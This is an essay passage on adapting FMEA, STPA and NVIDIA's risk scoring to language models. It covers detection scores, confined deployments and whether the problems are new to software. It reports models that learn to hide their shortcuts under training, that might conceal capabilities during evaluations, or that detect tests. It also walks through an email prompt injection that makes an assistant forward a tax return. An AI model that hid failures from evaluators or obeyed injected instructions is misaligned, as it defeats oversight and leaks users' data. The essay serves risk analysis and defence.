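The RPN for the parent is seven times the RPN for the hospital. Severity is 9 in both cases because a child may receive the dose. Occurrence differs because parents may leave out the child's weight or confuse milligrams with millilitres, and detection differs because nobody checks the answer a parent receives. Severity also changes for the novelist. All three scores depend on how the model is used, so a developer who publishes "wrong dose: 504" is describing a particular use as well as the model.

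It is better for the developer to record the use in every row than to score every failure by its worst plausible use, even though one failure of the model may then need several rows. Scoring by the worst use is cautious, but severity would no longer help to rank the rows, as already happens with the detector's training pipeline.

### A company's score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, has published a scoring system that resembles the RPN. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define risk as likelihood × severity × observability, or in more detail

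risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other four measures from 0.5 to 2, so the result lies between 1 and 64. A high score for detectability means that a hazard is hard to detect, as in an FMEA.

Severity here depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, not on how many people are hurt or how badly. If an assistant permanently deletes a holiday photograph, the harm is permanent and instantaneous, which gives a severity of 4. If a wrong dose kills a patient over several hours, an analyst might call the harm permanent and rapid, which gives a severity of 3.

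Before this scoring, NVIDIA accounts for a model's use by placing the model in a class from 1 to 5. The class is the highest of three ratings, for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The same kind of object detector gets a higher class for recognising surgical instruments than for monitoring stock in a shop. A frontier model, meaning one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, belongs in class 5 because nobody has defined everything it can do. For class 5 models, an independent committee has to approve a detailed assessment.

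Stelling and colleagues praise NVIDIA for dividing severity into parts and adding observability, but they find it unclear how the company scores each part. They want the scores to follow from a step-by-step account of how the harm would occur. They also criticise the lack of a risk tolerance, a stated level above which a risk is unacceptable. NVIDIA calculates a score before and after protective measures but doesn't specify how low the second score must be.

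The arithmetic supports the criticism of how the scores are derived. NVIDIA's template gives disinformation a risk score of 49 before protective measures and 5 afterwards, but no combination of values on the published scales produces 49. The closest possible results are 48 and 64. The numbers may only be placeholders, but readers can't learn from the template how to score a hazard.

The system may still be in force. NVIDIA's document applies from August 2025, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed no update to it in late 2025 in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In October 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance on the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. According to Scale AI, the guidance groups the risks into categories of harm and includes evaluations to measure them. This may be more useful than a single score, because other people can repeat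 a test. But the guidance doesn't establish that NVIDIA has abandoned the old formula.

AI companies commonly lack clear risk limits. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Several companies have since published fuller policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Companies may be avoiding numbers partly because nobody knows how to calculate them well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists estimating severity and likelihood as an open problem.

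### Scoring the chance of catching it

A detection score depends on a control having some fixed chance of catching a failure, as when a self-test reveals a dead cable. Many language model failures produce no signal that a control could catch. Vinay gives the example of a conversation that grows too long for the model to process in full. The model loses the earlier parts and continues as if the instructions in them had never existed, without an error message. When a company saves money by shortening texts or using a weaker model, users often notice the decline long before monitoring detects it.

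Repairs can also make a test less informative. If an assistant has 1,000 kinds of failure and a test reveals 900 of them, the test deserves a good detection score. After the developers correct all 900, the same test finds nothing, although 100 kinds remain. The detection score for each of those should be 10.

Unlike a cable, a trained model can adapt to its tests, which may even increase the number of hidden failures. Training against a test can teach the model to pass it without removing the failure, as when Google's accidental penalty made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts. Stelling and colleagues add that advanced models might deliberately conceal dangerous capabilities during an evaluation.

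The developers can keep a second test that they never use for training or for choosing repairs. If the first test finds nothing and the second finds 40 failures, the first is no longer informative. They can also seed failures, as in mutation testing, and count how many the control finds. Records that the model doesn't write, such as a log of the files it changed, are harder for it to distort than its own account of its work.

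None of this yields a reliable score for a model that detects when it is being tested. Gutfraind and Bier recommend treating language models increasingly as potential adversaries, and using the same defences against them as against human intruders. In an FMEA, this would mean giving no credit for a control that works only if the model cooperates.

### Harm with every part working

In an FMEA, analysts ask how each part might fail, so they may overlook harm that occurs when no part fails. Suppose a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax return, and the user asks the assistant for a summary of new messages. The mail program delivers the email, the harness adds the email's text to the prompt, the model follows an instruction in its prompt, and the mail program sends the tax return to the stranger. Each part does what its developers asked, unless they had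 told the model to ignore instructions in emails. Vinay calls this prompt injection and attributes it to many systems combining untrusted text with their own instructions.

The usual advice is to replace FMEA with STPA. Here, the loss to prevent is private documents reaching a stranger, and the action to examine is sending a message. Sending is unsafe if the assistant has read text from an unknown person and the user hasn't approved the recipient, so the harness must ask the user first. Analysts can derive this requirement without deciding which part failed.

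In the study of text-to-image models, FMEA and STPA both revealed filters that removed too much or too little. The STPA also found problems between teams, which an FMEA of the model and its two filters has no row for. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements delivered them too late for the product team to build the filters. That delay could lead to poor pictures, harmful pictures and a lack of diversity in the training data. The STPA also revealed that the product team received no results from the filter that checked finished pictures, so it couldn't learn from them.

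Analysts doing a more careful FMEA could have included such a row by treating "send the requirements" as a step in the process. STPA's advantage is that its diagram prompts analysts to look for such messages. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results of either method depend heavily on how the analysts map the system.

STPA also leaves several of the earlier difficulties unsolved. Analysts have to know the circumstances in which an action is unsafe. This is feasible for "send a message" or "delete a file", but "answer a question" may have as many circumstances as there are users. STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so it avoids doubtful occurrence scores but doesn't rank what a company should deal with first. It seems best suited to an assistant's tools, where the harness can block an unsafe action, and less suited to what the assistant writes.

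### Confining the analysis to one deployment

Most of the difficulties shrink if a team analyses the hospital's dosing tool instead of the model behind it. The tool's function fits into one sentence. Its users are hospital staff, most of whom have no reason to attack it, and the severity of a wrong dose is clear. NVIDIA accepts a version of this argument. Simkin and colleagues allow a model to move from class 5 to class 4 if the company evaluates it under well-defined conditions and then uses technical measures to restrict it to those conditions.

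The restriction matters as much as the evaluation. A system prompt instruction to answer only questions about doses is weak, because the model may not follow it or a user may override it with a prompt. A form that accepts only a drug, an age and a weight is much stronger, but it removes most of what makes the model general-purpose, and the hospital might do better with an ordinary program that looks up the dose.

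Even in a confined deployment, the hospital doesn't know which weaknesses the model acquired in training. A detection score is also unreliable if the hospital's test resembles the developer's own. The analysis becomes outdated when the developer replaces the model, so the hospital would need notice of every change and would have to repeat its tests each time. A developer with 10,000 business customers can't analyse every use, but it could tell customers which kinds of error it has measured and under what conditions.

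Open chat is the hardest case, because a company can't restrict it to one use without turning it into a different product. The company could treat the most dangerous questions as separate small deployments. For instance, the harness could detect questions about doses and answer them only from approved leaflets. If users ask 100,000 such questions a day and the harness detects 98% of them, 2,000 still reach the model without this protection. That would be a considerable improvement, but someone must first think to single out questions about doses.

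### Whether complex software already had these problems

An experienced software engineer may object that none of this is new. A spreadsheet program has no fixed use either, and an error in it may spoil a school timetable or an estimate of the steel a bridge needs. Every copy of an operating system has the same bugs, attackers search for them, and nobody has ever finished a list of the ways a large program can fail. The classical analyses had trouble with interactions between parts long before language models.

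The history of the proposed remedies supports this view. Li and colleagues mention that researchers applied the Good-Turing idea to software testing in 2018. The system-theoretic approach behind STPA was a response to the complexity of software and its interactions. Gutfraind and Bier argue that engineers in many fields have long managed risks they could not list or quantify. They recommend HAZOP, the system-theoretic approach and a form of FMEA as qualitative tools, alongside fail-safe designs, layered defences and safety margins, which are useful because engineers can choose them without predicting every load.

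There is still little evidence that such methods carry over to language models. Gutfraind and Bier cite one project in which reviewers searched a catalogue of more than 100 strategies for ways to reduce invented answers, and judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. This shows that reviewers can find ideas in the catalogue, but not that those ideas reduced invented answers.

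The objection is strongest for the incomplete list of failures, the shared weaknesses and the dependence of severity on use, and weaker for the division into parts. People can use a spreadsheet for anything, but its function for adding a column has a stated purpose, and a programmer can test that function alone and correct it without affecting the one that sorts names. A language model has no separate function for adding numbers or recommending doses, so developers who train it to recommend better doses also have to repeat tests of seemingly unrelated abilities.

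When people test a model for a fault, training can unintentionally make that fault harder to find. This doesn't normally happen with a bug in a spreadsheet, although programmers do sometimes write code that passes a test without solving the problem. An engineer who brings methods from ordinary software to a language model can therefore keep most of the advice about layers, margins and monitoring, but should trust a passed test less.
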